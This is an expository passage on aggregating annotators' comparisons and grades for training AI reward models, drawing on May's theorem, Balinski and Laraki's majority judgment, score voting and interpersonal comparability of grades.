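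Ge and colleagues propose one of two theoretical ways to restore unanimity. Their rule fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it picks the response with the highest Copeland score among the remaining responses that a linear reward could place there without reversing a unanimous preference. The rule satisfies unanimity and follows the majorities whenever they form an order that a linear reward can produce, but it assumes that each annotator's ranking fits a linear reward.

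Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual training method but change the data. If the differences between compared responses point equally often in every direction of the feature space and all have the same length, a linear fit respects every unanimous preference, including those on pairs nobody has compared. The fit can still go against the majority. They doubt that this is always a fault, since following the majority on every pair would mean switching entirely from one group's taste to another's as the first group's share fell from 51% to 49%. Developers can easily rescale the lengths, but evening out the directions may require reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones.

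### Whether one more comparison helps the preferred response

Under majority rule, a vote for A never hurts A. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the same is true in training, using six of Meta's Llama models. The experiments used direct preference optimization, which applies the Bradley-Terry penalty to the language model instead of a separate reward model. After a training step on a comparison, the preferred response's score sometimes fell, and the rejected response's score sometimes rose.

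Bareilles and colleagues prove that the gap between the two scores still moves the right way, under certain conditions. Suppose training has reached a point where any small change to the parameters would increase the penalty. If the developer adds a comparison in favor of A over B with a very small weight, ε, the gap changes by approximately

$$\varepsilon\,(1-p)\,v^{\top}H^{-1}v$$

Here p is the model's current probability that an annotator prefers A, v describes how the gap responds to each parameter, and H describes how sharply the penalty curves around the minimum. If the parameters affect the gap and the penalty curves upward in every direction, the expression is positive, so the gap grows in A's favor. For a linear reward with suitable regularization, the gap can't shrink, no matter how many such comparisons the developer adds.

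This result is close to positive responsiveness, because an extra comparison breaks an exact tie between two rewards. But May's condition concerns tied votes. When responses share parameters, two responses with equal votes can have unequal rewards, and one more vote may not be enough to reverse their order.

A's own score has no such guarantee. A companion paper, *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025), gives an example in which A has 1 unit of some feature and B has 2. A comparison that favors A suggests that less of the feature is better. If the feature's weight falls from 0 to −0.5, A's score drops to −0.5 and B's to −1. A is now ahead of B but behind any response that lacks the feature. An annotator's preference for A could therefore make a language model trained on these scores write A less often.

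Bareilles and colleagues give a condition that prevents this, but they consider it highly unlikely to hold for language models. When each response's reward can be set independently, a comparison in A's favor never lowers A's reward relative to any other response's. The failure comes from generalizing from one response to another, so a model with shared parameters may also have it when trained on grades.

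### Checks on the data

Some guarantees can fail before training begins because of how the developer collected the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't depend on who gave each label, and it treats the two responses symmetrically. But it counts each label separately, so an annotator who labels more comparisons has more influence on the result.

If annotators supply different numbers of labels, training doesn't give them equal influence. Suppose one annotator labels 1,000 pairs and nine others label 50 each. The first annotator supplies 69% of the data, and because all the pairs share parameters, that annotator's taste affects the rewards of responses that only the others judged. If the first annotator swapped opinions with one of the others, the reward model would change, which anonymity should rule out. A developer can check for this by counting labels per annotator, and can correct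 it by capping the number or giving each label from a prolific annotator less weight. Weighting also makes the mistakes of people who labeled only a few pairs count for more.

The winner can also depend on how many labels the developer collects for each pair, even if the annotators and their opinions stay the same. In the example with five annotators, B won because every pair counted equally. If the developer collected far more comparisons between A and B than between either of them and C, the direct vote between A and B would outweigh the comparisons with C, and A would have the higher reward.

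Neutrality can fail if annotators favor a response because of its position on the screen. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume in their proof that the order of presentation doesn't matter. Suppose that, when two responses are equally good, 60% of annotators choose the one on the left. If the new model's response is always on the left, the fit gives it a lead of 0.41, the same lead it would get if 60% of annotators really preferred it. Randomizing the order turns the vote on such a pair into an even split. A developer can test for the bias by counting how often the left-hand response wins, or by showing some pairs again with the sides reversed.

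Finally, many datasets have only one label per pair, so there is no vote to which May's theorem could apply. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) treats this as the usual case in practice. It finds that the single labels act like majority votes, and that the reward model still gives the highest score to a response that wins all its comparisons.

But a response that wins every label need not be the one most annotators would choose. Take the five annotators again and suppose that each pair is labeled by one of them, picked at random each time. A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, because it always beats C and beats A with probability 0.4. In the remaining 24% of cases the labels form a cycle, although the majority preferences don't. So A is less likely than B to win all its labels, even though a majority prefers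 A to each of the other responses.

A large dataset can compensate for this to some extent, because a reward model trained on many similar pairs combines their labels through its shared parameters. How much it combines them depends on which pairs the network treats as similar, and nobody chose that as a voting rule. The developer has to ask several people about a particular pair to find out what the majority thinks of it. If 60% of a large population prefers A, a single label has a 60% chance of matching the majority, while a majority vote of 25 people has about an 85% chance, by the arithmetic of the jury theorem.

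## What the same conditions permit when annotators give grades

May's conditions still make sense when annotators grade both responses in a pair, but many rules now meet them instead of one, including rules that pick opposite winners from the same grades. Fewer rules remain if a developer also wants a consistent order among three or more responses. Majority rule fails this requirement, but averaging meets it, as does majority judgment, the median rule that Balinski and Laraki propose.

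### May's conditions on one pair

Suppose n annotators grade responses A and B from 1 to 5, and annotator i gives A the grade a<sub>i</sub> and B the grade b<sub>i</sub>. An aggregation rule takes these n pairs of grades and returns a win for A, a win for B or a tie. May's conditions become:

- Anonymity: if annotators exchange their pairs of grades, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if A and B exchange grades on every annotator's ballot, the result flips.
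- Positive responsiveness: if A is tied or ahead and one annotator raises A's grade or lowers B's, A wins.

Positive responsiveness is more demanding for grades than for comparisons, because an annotator who already favors A can still move further in A's favor, which a comparison doesn't allow. For example, an annotator who graded A 4 and B 3 can raise A to 5, and if A and B were tied overall, the condition requires that change to make A win.

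We can build a large family of rules that meet all three conditions. Choose a function g(x, y) for how much an annotator counts in A's favor after grading A x and B y. The function must change sign when the two grades trade places, so that g(y, x) = −g(x, y), and it must increase with x. Then add it up over the annotators:

$$S = g(a_1,b_1) + g(a_2,b_2) + \dots + g(a_n,b_n)$$

A wins if S is positive, B wins if S is negative, and they tie if S is zero. Anonymity holds because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. Neutrality holds because swapping A's and B's grades reverses the sign of every term. If S is zero or positive and one annotator raises A's grade, that annotator's term increases and S is then positive, so A wins. Lowering B's grade has the same effect.

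One simple choice for g is the difference between the two grades raised to a power p, keeping its sign. Here are five annotators whose grades show how much depends on p:

| Annotator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade for A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Grade for B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Difference | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −4 |

The sum is 4 − 4<sup>p</sup>. When p is 0.5, the sum is 2 and A wins. When p is 1, it is 0 and the responses tie. When p is 2, it is −12 and B wins. All three rules meet May's conditions, and they give all three possible results.

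A higher p gives more weight to the size of the gaps relative to the number of annotators on each side. At p = 1 the rule is score voting, since the response with the higher total also has the higher average. The family contains infinitely many rules. If m annotators prefer A by one grade and k prefer B by two, A wins exactly when m/k is greater than 2<sup>p</sup>, so any two values of p give different winners for some m and k.

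The same freedom exists when annotators state the strength of a preference instead of grading each response. In *Preference intensities and majority decisions based on difference of support between alternatives*, García-Lapresta and Llamazares record each judgment as a number from 0 (absolute preference for B) to 1 (absolute preference for A), with 0.5 for indifference. In their example, three people prefer A, with strengths of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, and two always prefer B, but the strength of those two preferences varies. If the two answer 0.2 and 0.3, the total is 2.6 out of 5 and A wins. If they answer 0.1 and 0.3, the total is 2.5, a tie. If they answer 0.1 and 0, the total is 2.2 and B wins. So a developer who turns "better" and "much better" into numbers and adds them up is choosing a function like g, and that choice can decide the winner.

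Majority rule doesn't quite belong to the family. It counts each annotator as +1, 0 or −1, so an annotator who gives B a 3 counts as +1 whether they give A a 4 or a 5. Suppose one annotator gives A a 4 and B a 3, and another gives A a 3 and B a 4. The vote is tied, and it stays tied if the first annotator raises A to 5. Majority rule therefore satisfies only weak monotonicity when applied to grades. May's theorem still holds, because the first annotator's comparison of the two responses didn't change.

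On a single pair, using the average grade to break tied votes easily fixes this. When an annotator raises A's grade, either the vote moves toward A, or the vote stays the same and A's average goes up. With this tie-break, majority rule meets all of May's conditions for grades. So these conditions alone are no reason to abandon majority rule on a single pair, though they do require the tie-break.

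### What a third response excludes

Balinski and Laraki add two conditions for larger sets of responses, transitivity and independence of other options. Transitivity means that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. The rules in the family above satisfy independence because they rank each pair using only the grades of those two responses, but most of them are not transitive.

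Suppose three annotators grade three responses:

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 3 |

A's grades minus B's are +2, +2 and −4. With p at 2, the sum is 4 + 4 − 16 = −8, so B beats A. Comparing B with C and C with A gives the same three differences in another order, so C beats B and A beats C. With p at 0.5, the sum is about 0.83 and the cycle reverses. Majority rule also produces a cycle, with each comparison decided by two votes to one. With p at 1, the sum is zero and all three responses tie.

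We can use the same arrangement to find every transitive rule in the family. Replace 5, 3 and 1 with any three grades x, y and z. Each of the three contests then has the same sum:

$$g(x,y)+g(y,z)+g(z,x)$$

If this isn't zero, the responses form a cycle, so a transitive rule needs it to be zero for every choice of grades. Since g changes sign when its arguments trade places, we can rearrange the equation as g(x, y) = g(x, z) − g(y, z). Now fix z at the lowest grade and write u(x) for g(x, 1). The result is

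$$g(x,y)=u(x)-u(y)$$

The only transitive rules in the family are therefore those that give each grade a fixed value, u, and compare the totals. Score voting uses the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, but any increasing values would also work.

Economists found the same equation in regret theory, which describes how people choose between gambles. In its basic form, a person compares what two gambles would pay in each possible state of the world and adds up the expected regret or satisfaction. Bikhchandani and Segal (2014) explain in *Transitive regret over statistically independent lotteries* that such choices are transitive only if regret is a difference between two utilities, and that the theory then reduces to ordinary expected utility. When annotators give grades, each annotator corresponds to one state of the world.

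Majority judgment summarizes each response's grades separately and then compares the summaries. It is outside this family because it never compares an annotator's grade for A with that annotator's grade for B.

### Balinski and Laraki's theorem

Balinski and Laraki prove that infinitely many rules meet May's conditions for grades together with transitivity and independence of other options. They also prove that each of these rules depends only on the responses' grade distributions and always ranks one response above another if its grades dominate the other's.

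Infinitely many rules qualify, because every increasing set of values for the grades gives one. A developer could value a 5 at 5 points, 6 points or 60. Many of these rules agree when the group is small, since five annotators using five grades can produce only 126 different grade distributions. But with larger groups, differences in the values eventually lead to different rankings.

To prove that only the distributions count, we need to show that two responses with the same distribution must tie. We can use the five-annotator example above, because A's grades of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1 are B's grades in a different order. We add a response A′ with the same grades as A, except that annotators 1 and 5 have swapped theirs. By independence of other options, adding A′ doesn't affect the order of A and B.

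| Annotator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade for A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Grade for A′ | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Suppose the rule ranks A above A′. If annotators 1 and 5 exchange their pairs of grades, A must still rank above A′, by anonymity. But the exchange gives A the grades that A′ had, and A′ the grades that A had, so by neutrality A′ must now rank above A. This is a contradiction, so the rule can't rank A above A′. The same argument shows that it can't rank A′ above A, which leaves a tie.

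We can get from A′ to B by repeating the step. We trade the grades of annotators 2 and 5, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 5. This gives (1, 2, 4, 5, 3), then (1, 2, 3, 5, 4), and finally (1, 2, 3, 4, 5), which are B's grades. Each response in the chain ties with the one before it, so by transitivity A ties with B. A similar chain connects any two responses with the same distribution, so p = 0.5 and p = 2, which each picked a winner from these grades, can't satisfy the longer list of conditions.

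Suppose A's grades dominate B's. By the first part of the proof, it doesn't matter who gave which grade, so we can list each response's grades from high to low and assign them to annotators in that order. Now take two copies of B, which must tie, and raise one copy's grades, one annotator at a time, until they match A's. By positive responsiveness, the first raise breaks the tie, and each later raise keeps that copy ahead. A therefore ranks above B.

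Unanimous preference is a special case of dominance. If every annotator grades A higher than B, A's highest grade is above B's highest, A's second-highest is above B's second-highest, and so on. Every rule covered by the theorem therefore respects unanimity when applied directly to the grades, but a reward model trained on those grades may violate it.

Balinski and Laraki describe a real case in which majority rule picks a winner but the theorem requires a tie. In 2015, a jury of six at Université Paris-Dauphine graded six students applying for doctoral fellowships on a five-step scale from "Insufficient" to "Excellent". Students D and E both received one "Very Good", four "Good" and one "Passable". Two jurors graded D higher, one graded E higher, and three gave them equal grades. D therefore beats E by majority rule, but the two tie under any rule the theorem covers.

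The same jury's grades suggest that dominance can often decide which of two students ranks higher, without any choice of rule. One student's grades dominated the other's in 13 of the 15 possible pairs, and the majority vote favored the dominating student in all 13. The remaining pairs are D and E, and B and C. Different rules give different results for B and C.

### Why a median needs a tie-break

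When voters can give grades, whether a median rule meets May's conditions depends on how it breaks ties, although median rules and score voting are both commonly said to meet them. *The strange “Majority Judgment”* (Laslier, 2018) points out that changing one grade usually leaves the median where it was. Suppose responses A and B both have grades of 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If one annotator raises a 4 for A to a 5, both medians are still 3, and a rule that uses only medians still produces a tie. Such a rule satisfies weak monotonicity but not positive responsiveness. It never ranks a dominating response below the one it dominates, but it may leave them tied.

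Majority judgment breaks the tie by removing one median grade from each response and comparing the new medians, repeating this until they differ. When an even number of grades remains, it uses the lower of the two middle grades as the median. In the example, it removes a 3, a 2, a 4 and a 1 from each response, in that order. A has a 5 left and B has a 4, so A wins.

This tie-break restores positive responsiveness in every case. Majority judgment starts in the middle of a response's grades, listed from high to low, and works outward. Raising one of A's grades can't lower the grade at any position in the list, and must raise it in at least one. The first change the procedure reaches is therefore in A's favor. So A stays ahead if it was already ahead, and wins if it was tied with B, which happens only when their grade distributions are identical.

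The fellowship jury's grades for students B and C show the tie-break deciding a real case:

| | Excellent | Very Good | Good | Passable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student B | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Student C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both medians are "Very Good", and they are still equal after one removal. After the second, B's median is "Very Good" and C's is "Good", so B wins. B also has the higher average if the steps between grades are equal. But three jurors graded C higher and two graded B higher, so majority rule would have chosen C.

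According to *Tie-breaking the Highest Median* (Fabre, 2020), several other ways to break ties between medians are monotonic and, unlike majority judgment, continuous. One of them, central judgment, compares the relative shares of people whose grades are above and below the median. If a rule used only these shares to break ties, raising a 4 to a 5 when the median is 3 would make no difference, because that grade was already above the median. A developer who wants full positive responsiveness would therefore need to check whether a median rule has a tie-break and what it does if responses are still tied afterward.

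All the rules below satisfy anonymity, neutrality and independence of other options. They differ on the remaining points:

| Rule | Does one raised grade always break a tie? | Is the order consistent for three or more responses? | What happens to a dominating response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | No | No | It can lose |
| Majority rule, with the average breaking ties | Yes | No | It can lose |
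| Differences raised to the power 2 | Yes | No | It can lose |
| Median alone | No | Yes | It wins or ties |
| Majority judgment | Yes | Yes | It wins |
| Score voting | Yes | Yes | It wins |

A rule can meet every condition in the table and still go against a large majority. Laslier gives an example with 101 voters in which 100 prefer one candidate but the other has the higher median. The same can happen on a scale from 1 to 5. Suppose 50 annotators give A a 5 and B a 4, another 50 give A a 2 and B a 1, and the last one gives A a 2 and B a 3. A's median is 2 and B's is 3, so B wins under majority judgment. If the last annotator had also graded A higher, A would have dominated B, and every rule covered by the theorem would have chosen A.

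Under score voting on a five-step scale, however, A must have the higher average if more than 80% of annotators grade it higher. Each annotator who grades A higher adds at least 1 point to A's total lead, and each one who grades B higher subtracts at most 4. In the example with 101 annotators, A's average is about 3.5 and B's is about 2.5.

### When neither response dominates

Suppose five annotators grade the two explanations of the blue sky. Three slightly prefer A, the plain one. The other two strongly prefer B, the thorough one, because they think A leaves out too much.

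| Annotator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade for A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Grade for B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The three main rules give these results:

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 3 votes | 2 votes | A |
| Median grade | 4 | 3 | A |
| Average grade | 3.0 | 3.4 | B |

A's grades, from high to low, are 4, 4, 4, 2 and 1, and B's are 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3. A is higher in third place, and B is higher in fourth and fifth. Neither response dominates, so Balinski and Laraki's theorem permits either result. A developer could accept every condition discussed so far and still have to choose between the average and the median, or find further conditions that only one rule meets.

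Majority rule and the median agree here, but for different reasons. Suppose A and B keep the same grade distributions, but B's two 4s come from annotators who also gave A a 4. The pairs of grades, with A's first, could then be (4, 4), (4, 4), (4, 3), (2, 3) and (1, 3). B now wins the majority vote by two to one, with two annotators indifferent, while the medians and averages stay the same.

Even a developer who chooses to add up points still has to decide how many points each grade is worth. Suppose the guidelines define a 4 as good enough to show to a user, and the developer considers the step from 3 to 4 much more important than the others. The developer might then assign the five grades 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8 points, which gives A 24 points and B 23, so A wins. This rule meets the same conditions as ordinary score voting.

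### When the majority prefers the dominated response

If we change one grade in the example that compared different powers, majority rule elects a response whose grades are dominated by the other's. Annotator 4 now gives B a 5 instead of a 4:

| Annotator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade for A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Grade for B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Sorted from high to low, A's grades from five annotators are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and B's are 5, 5, 3, 2 and 1. B's second grade is higher than A's, and the rest are equal. But A wins the majority vote, because three annotators prefer A, one prefers B and one is indifferent. Balinski and Laraki call this the domination paradox.

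The loser's advantage in grades can be much larger. De Swart's *How to Choose a President, Mayor, Chair* gives an example with five voters and a six-step scale. Three voters prefer one candidate by one step, and two prefer the other by four steps. The first candidate wins three to two, although when each candidate's grades are sorted from highest to lowest, the second candidate's are one step higher at every position.

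Training on comparisons can have the same result. In another of de Swart's examples, seven voters grade three candidates on the same scale:

| | Grade for A | Grade for B | Grade for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 voters | Excellent | Poor | Reject |
| 2 voters | Good | Excellent | Very good |
| 2 voters | Poor | Acceptable | Excellent |

B wins 9 of its 14 comparisons, while A and C win 6 each, so B has the highest Borda score. Under the ideal conditions described earlier, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on these comparisons would rank B first. But A's grades dominate B's. A has three "Excellent" grades and two "Good", B has two "Excellent" and two "Acceptable", and all their other grades are "Poor".

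Balinski and Laraki consider it clearly unacceptable to elect a dominated candidate. Their argument doesn't depend on the size of the steps between grades, because the dominating response has the higher total whatever increasing values a developer gives the grades. So someone who rejects score voting because the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 4 to 5 can still accept the dominance test.

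The paradox is also a form of Dahl's problem of the intense minority. The dominating response has more points but fewer supporters, so its supporters must, on average, leave a larger gap between the two grades than its opponents do. The paradox couldn't occur if every annotator with a preference left the same gap.

But the dominance test depends on a grade meaning the same thing from every annotator. In the five-annotator example, B dominates A because annotator 5 gave B a 5. Suppose this annotator uses only the ends of the scale, and gives a 1 and a 5 where the others would have given a 2 and a 3. On the others' scale, A's grades would be 2, 3, 4, 5 and 2, and B's would be 1, 2, 3, 5 and 3. Sorted from high to low, A's grades are 5, 4, 3, 2, 2 and B's are 5, 3, 3, 2, 1, so A now dominates B. No annotator's preference has changed, and A wins the majority vote either way.

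Laslier accepts the objection that a slight majority can override a strong minority, but only when evaluations are "comparable from one voter to another". He says the hypothesis that all voters give the same meaning to a phrase such as "acceptable candidate" can seem dubious and unverifiable. He also argues that majority judgment doesn't solve the problem of intensity. In his example with 101 voters, the majority has strong preferences and the one dissenter a weak one, yet the dissenter's candidate wins. So even if the problem of intensity is a good reason to give up majority rule, it is no more a reason to use the median than the average.

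The theorem can't settle this disagreement, because it assumes that grades are comparable. May's anonymity condition requires the result to stay the same when two annotators exchange whole ballots. This requires no shared scale when a ballot contains only a comparison, but with grades it treats one annotator's 5 as equal to another's. A developer who doubts that the grades are comparable could require the result to stay the same when each annotator stretches or shifts their own scale. But then only the comparisons can affect the result, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

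So whether the paradox discredits majority rule depends on how annotators chose their grades. If written guidelines define a 1 as "contains a dangerous error" and annotators apply them consistently, annotator 5 has probably noticed something that matters more than three slight preferences for A, and the majority's choice would be hard to defend. If the grades are loose impressions of style, each annotator's ordering of the responses is probably more reliable than the assumption that a grade of 5 means the same thing to different annotators.

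There is little evidence that the paradox is common in practice. It didn't occur in the fellowship jury's grades or in the real answers to the 2012 French election poll. In the poll, Hollande's grades dominated Sarkozy's, and 47% of voters graded Hollande higher, while 40% graded Sarkozy higher. However, a jury and an election poll may not resemble annotators grading responses.

A developer who has several grades per response can measure how often this happens by sorting the grades for each pair and counting the pairs in which the majority prefers the dominated response. Those pairs are worth checking, starting with the annotators whose grades for the two responses differ most. If annotator 5 gives nearly every response a 1 or a 5, the paradox probably comes from how that person uses the scale. If annotator 5 usually gives 3s and 4s, a 1 for A is a good reason to reread A.

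## Deciding whether annotators' grades can be compared

Score voting and majority judgment can do more than majority rule because they treat one annotator's 4 as comparable with another's. Score voting averages the grades, which makes sense only if a step between two grades is worth the same to everyone. Majority judgment takes the median, so it needs only a shared understanding of what each grade means. A developer can therefore use what the annotators' scales have in common to work out which rules make sense.

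### A test for rules that use grades

In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen proposed a test for rules that combine measures of people's welfare, and it also works for grades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we first decide which changes to the numbers would preserve their information, as converting lengths from inches to centimeters does. A rule passes if none of these changes affects its result. If it fails, its result depends on information that the numbers don't contain.

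The permitted changes to grades represent what we don't know about annotators. Suppose an annotator gives response A a 2 and response B a 1, and we can't tell whether this person is strict or thinks both are poor. Then adding 2 to both grades shouldn't change the result.

### Private scales bring back majority rule

Suppose each annotator may stretch the grading scale in their own way, as long as better responses still get higher grades. As we saw in the previous section, only how each annotator ranks the responses can then affect the result, so with two responses May's theorem again leads to majority rule.

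A milder doubt is that each annotator's scale is private but linear. The steps on any one person's scale are equal, but we may multiply that person's grades by any positive number and add any number without changing what they mean. With only two responses, we can still use only the order of each annotator's grades. Multiplying 4 and 3 by 4 and subtracting 11 gives 5 and 1, and a similar calculation turns any two unequal grades into any other two in the same order.

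A third grade would show the relative sizes of the gaps between responses. If an annotator gives A a 5, B a 4 and C a 1, the gap between B and C is three times the gap between A and B, and no linear change alters that ratio. But a rule that satisfies independence of other options can't use the ratio to order A and B, because the ratio depends on C's grade. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) therefore conclude in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* that, given independence, private linear scales are no more useful than scales that show only an order. Sen had already shown that Arrow's theorem applies to private linear scales.

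A single point on the scale can be enough if it means the same thing to every annotator. Suppose annotators agree on what makes a response good enough to show to a user, and give a response 3 or more exactly when it meets that standard, but otherwise use the scale as they like. A developer can then count how many annotators pass each response by giving it at least a 3. If the only grades are pass and fail, a uniqueness result similar to May's holds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Goodin and Christian List proved in 2006 that ranking options by their number of passes, which political scientists call approval voting, is the only rule that meets adjusted versions of May's conditions, with a stronger form of anonymity.

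However, pass and fail grades can't separate a good response from an excellent one. Balinski and Laraki apply this rule to the fellowship jury's grades, counting "Good" or better as a pass. Students A and B tie with six passes each, although the original grades put A clearly ahead of B. C, D and E tie with five each.

### A shared unit allows averages

Suppose annotators agree on the size of a step but not on where the scale starts, so one might grade everything a point higher than another would. The extra point raises both responses' grades equally, so it cancels when we subtract B's grade from A's. A rule can therefore add up the differences across annotators, which is what score voting does when the same annotators grade both responses.

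d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that, under these assumptions, no other rule will do. Comparing totals is the only rule that gives a consistent order, satisfies anonymity and independence of other options, doesn't depend on anyone's zero point, and always favors a response that some annotators grade higher and none grade lower. Their theorem is about welfare, but we can see how the argument works with two responses that have the same total:

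| Step | Grades for A | Grades for B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Subtract each annotator's lower grade from both | 2, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Sort from high to low | 2, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Subtract again | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Sort again | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

Subtracting the same number from both of an annotator's grades only moves that person's zero point, so it can't change the result. Sorting can't change it either, because the rule depends only on the grade distributions. If A and B have equal totals, these steps make their lists identical, so A and B must tie. If A's total is higher, the same steps leave A with a positive grade when B has only zeros, so A wins.

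This narrows the infinite family of rules in the previous section to score voting with equally spaced points. But the theorem assumes that grades can be any number, and a scale from 1 to 5 has a maximum. A lenient annotator who gives a good response a 5 can't give a better one a higher grade, and correcting for leniency afterward can't recover the difference. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) mention this saturation as a common objection to grades, especially when the order of the best items matters most.

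The steps between grades also have to be equal, and numbering the grades 1 to 5 doesn't make them so. Balinski and Laraki point out that judges in sports such as diving raise a score from 9 to 9.5 much less readily than from 4.5 to 5. Danish schools tried to allow for this by giving their six grades the values 12, 10, 7, 4, 2 and 0. A developer could choose uneven values in the same way, but would need a reason to think annotators share them.

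### Shared grade words allow medians

Annotators may agree on what "good" and "very good" mean even if nobody knows how far apart the two grades are. We can then replace the numbers 1 to 5 with any other increasing numbers, as long as we use the same ones for everyone. In the last example with five annotators, changing the values to 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8 reversed the order of the totals. A's median remained higher than B's, since it rose from 4 to 7 while B's stayed at 3.

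Using a response's lowest grade, its second-highest grade or any other fixed position in its sorted list of grades would pass too. Balinski and Laraki report that the only rules that pass and also meet their monotonicity condition are those that compare such positions one after another until the grades differ. Majority judgment does this from the middle outward.

In *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) applies the same reasoning to scientists who grade rival theories on criteria such as accuracy and simplicity. He recommends majority judgment because adding or averaging grade words is meaningless, and any points assigned to them are arbitrary.

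But with medians, unlike averages, people who are indifferent among all the options can affect how those options are ranked. d'Aspremont and Gevers consider a further condition that rules this out. If grades have a shared meaning but the distances between them are unknown, the only two rules that meet all their conditions are comparing the lowest grades first and working up, and comparing the highest first and working down.

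Majority judgment fails the new condition. The three annotators gave response A grades of 4, 4 and 1 and response B grades of 3, 3 and 5, so A wins with a median of 4 against 3. If a fourth annotator gives both responses a 1, the lower middle grade becomes 1 for A and 3 for B, so B wins. The result under score voting doesn't change, because the fourth annotator adds the same amount to both totals.

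| What annotators have in common | What we don't know | What a rule may use |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the order on each ballot | How each person spaces the grades | Majority votes |
| One threshold with a fixed meaning | Everything else about each person's scale | The number of passes |
| The size of a step | Each person's zero point | Sums of differences |
| The meaning of each grade | The distances between grades | Medians and other fixed positions |
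| Meanings and distances | Nothing | Any of these |

Which row applies depends on what the grades measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, welfare is harder to compare between people if it means private pleasure than if it means something objective. Similarly, annotators can more easily share a standard for whether a response follows its instructions than for how much they enjoyed reading it. Balinski and Laraki stress that a grade measures merit, not a voter's satisfaction with the result. For example, left-wing French voters were delighted when Jacques Chirac beat the far-right Jean-Marie Le Pen in 2002, but most would probably still have graded Chirac "Fair" or "Poor".

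Majority rule still involves a judgment about how people compare, because it counts slight and strong preferences equally. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) accepts that collective choice doesn't require comparisons of welfare in a narrow sense, but argues that the old claim that it requires interpersonal comparisons holds up well in a broader sense.

### When different people grade different responses

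All of this assumes that the same annotators grade both responses. Many projects don't work that way, and then leniency alone can reverse an order on which everyone agrees. In the table below, the grades in parentheses are the ones that the annotators would have given but were never asked for:

| | Grade for A | Grade for B |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient annotator | 4 | (5) |
| Strict annotator | (2) | 3 |

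Both annotators would put B one grade above A. But one graded only A, giving it a 4, and the other graded only B, giving it a 3, so A scores higher. Sharing a unit doesn't make their grades comparable here, because a person's zero point cancels only if the same person grades both responses. Majority rule can't help either, because nobody has compared A with B.

Morreau's *Grading in Groups* shows that even dominance is unreliable in this situation. Jack and Jill each take two tests, and two teachers share the marking. Mr. Easy gives a B for any score from 60%, while Ms. Measly requires at least 85% for a B and may give a D for anything up to 65%. Jack's papers deserve 63% and 88%. Easy marks the weaker one and Measly the stronger, so Jack gets two Bs. Jill's papers deserve 64% and 89%, but Measly marks the weaker one, so Jill gets a D and a B. Jack's grades dominate Jill's, although her papers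 are better.

Morreau then proves that, in general, if nothing is known about where graders draw the lines between grades, no rule that meets grading versions of Arrow's conditions can guarantee a ranking that matches the graders' underlying opinions, however we combine those opinions. A rule can guarantee this if everyone is known to draw the lines in the same places. The proof assumes that merit comes in infinitely fine degrees with no best or worst. Morreau admits this is unrealistic but expects the assumption could be relaxed. Morreau knows of no study that measures how often false impressions like Jack's lead occur.

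Large random groups of annotators reduce the problem. Suppose annotators' leniency follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a grade, and annotators would on average grade B 0.3 higher than A. If five people grade A and five others grade B, differences in leniency will put A ahead about 17% of the time, without any other errors. With 50 people for each response, this happens about 0.1% of the time, but few projects can afford 50 grades for every response.

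### Overlap, descriptions and corrections

The most direct remedy is to have the same people grade both responses. If the same five people grade A and B, any strictness or generosity affects both responses equally and cancels out in the comparison. The developer still pays for ten grades, but has to plan which annotators grade which responses instead of sending each new response to whoever is free.

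A cheaper version has every annotator grade a few of the same responses. Suppose the lenient annotator and the strict one also give a response C a 3 and a 1, respectively. This suggests that the lenient annotator is two grades more generous. Subtracting 2 from that annotator's 4 for A gives A a 2, below B's 3, which restores the right order. But if the strict annotator had carelessly given C a 2, the correction would produce a tie. And if the lenient annotator simply likes C more, the developer would mistake a difference in taste for a difference in leniency. Using more shared responses of varied kinds makes both errors less likely.

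Written descriptions of the grades help prevent annotators from using them differently. Balinski and Laraki cite a pain scale on which a 7 means that the pain makes it hard to concentrate and interferes with sleep, but the patient can still function with effort. Guidelines for annotators can be just as concrete, but writing and testing them takes work, as does training people to use them.

Morreau doubts that descriptions can remove all the uncertainty, because terms such as "very good" and "high standards" also mean different things to different people. He cites studies in which graduate students and members of a Dutch science advisory board interpreted expressions like "likely" very differently. Precise thresholds are possible when a grade measures just one thing, such as how often a politician votes with a lobby group. If a grade covers several qualities, people will also weigh those qualities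 differently. A developer could ask for a separate grade on each quality, but would then have to decide how to combine them.

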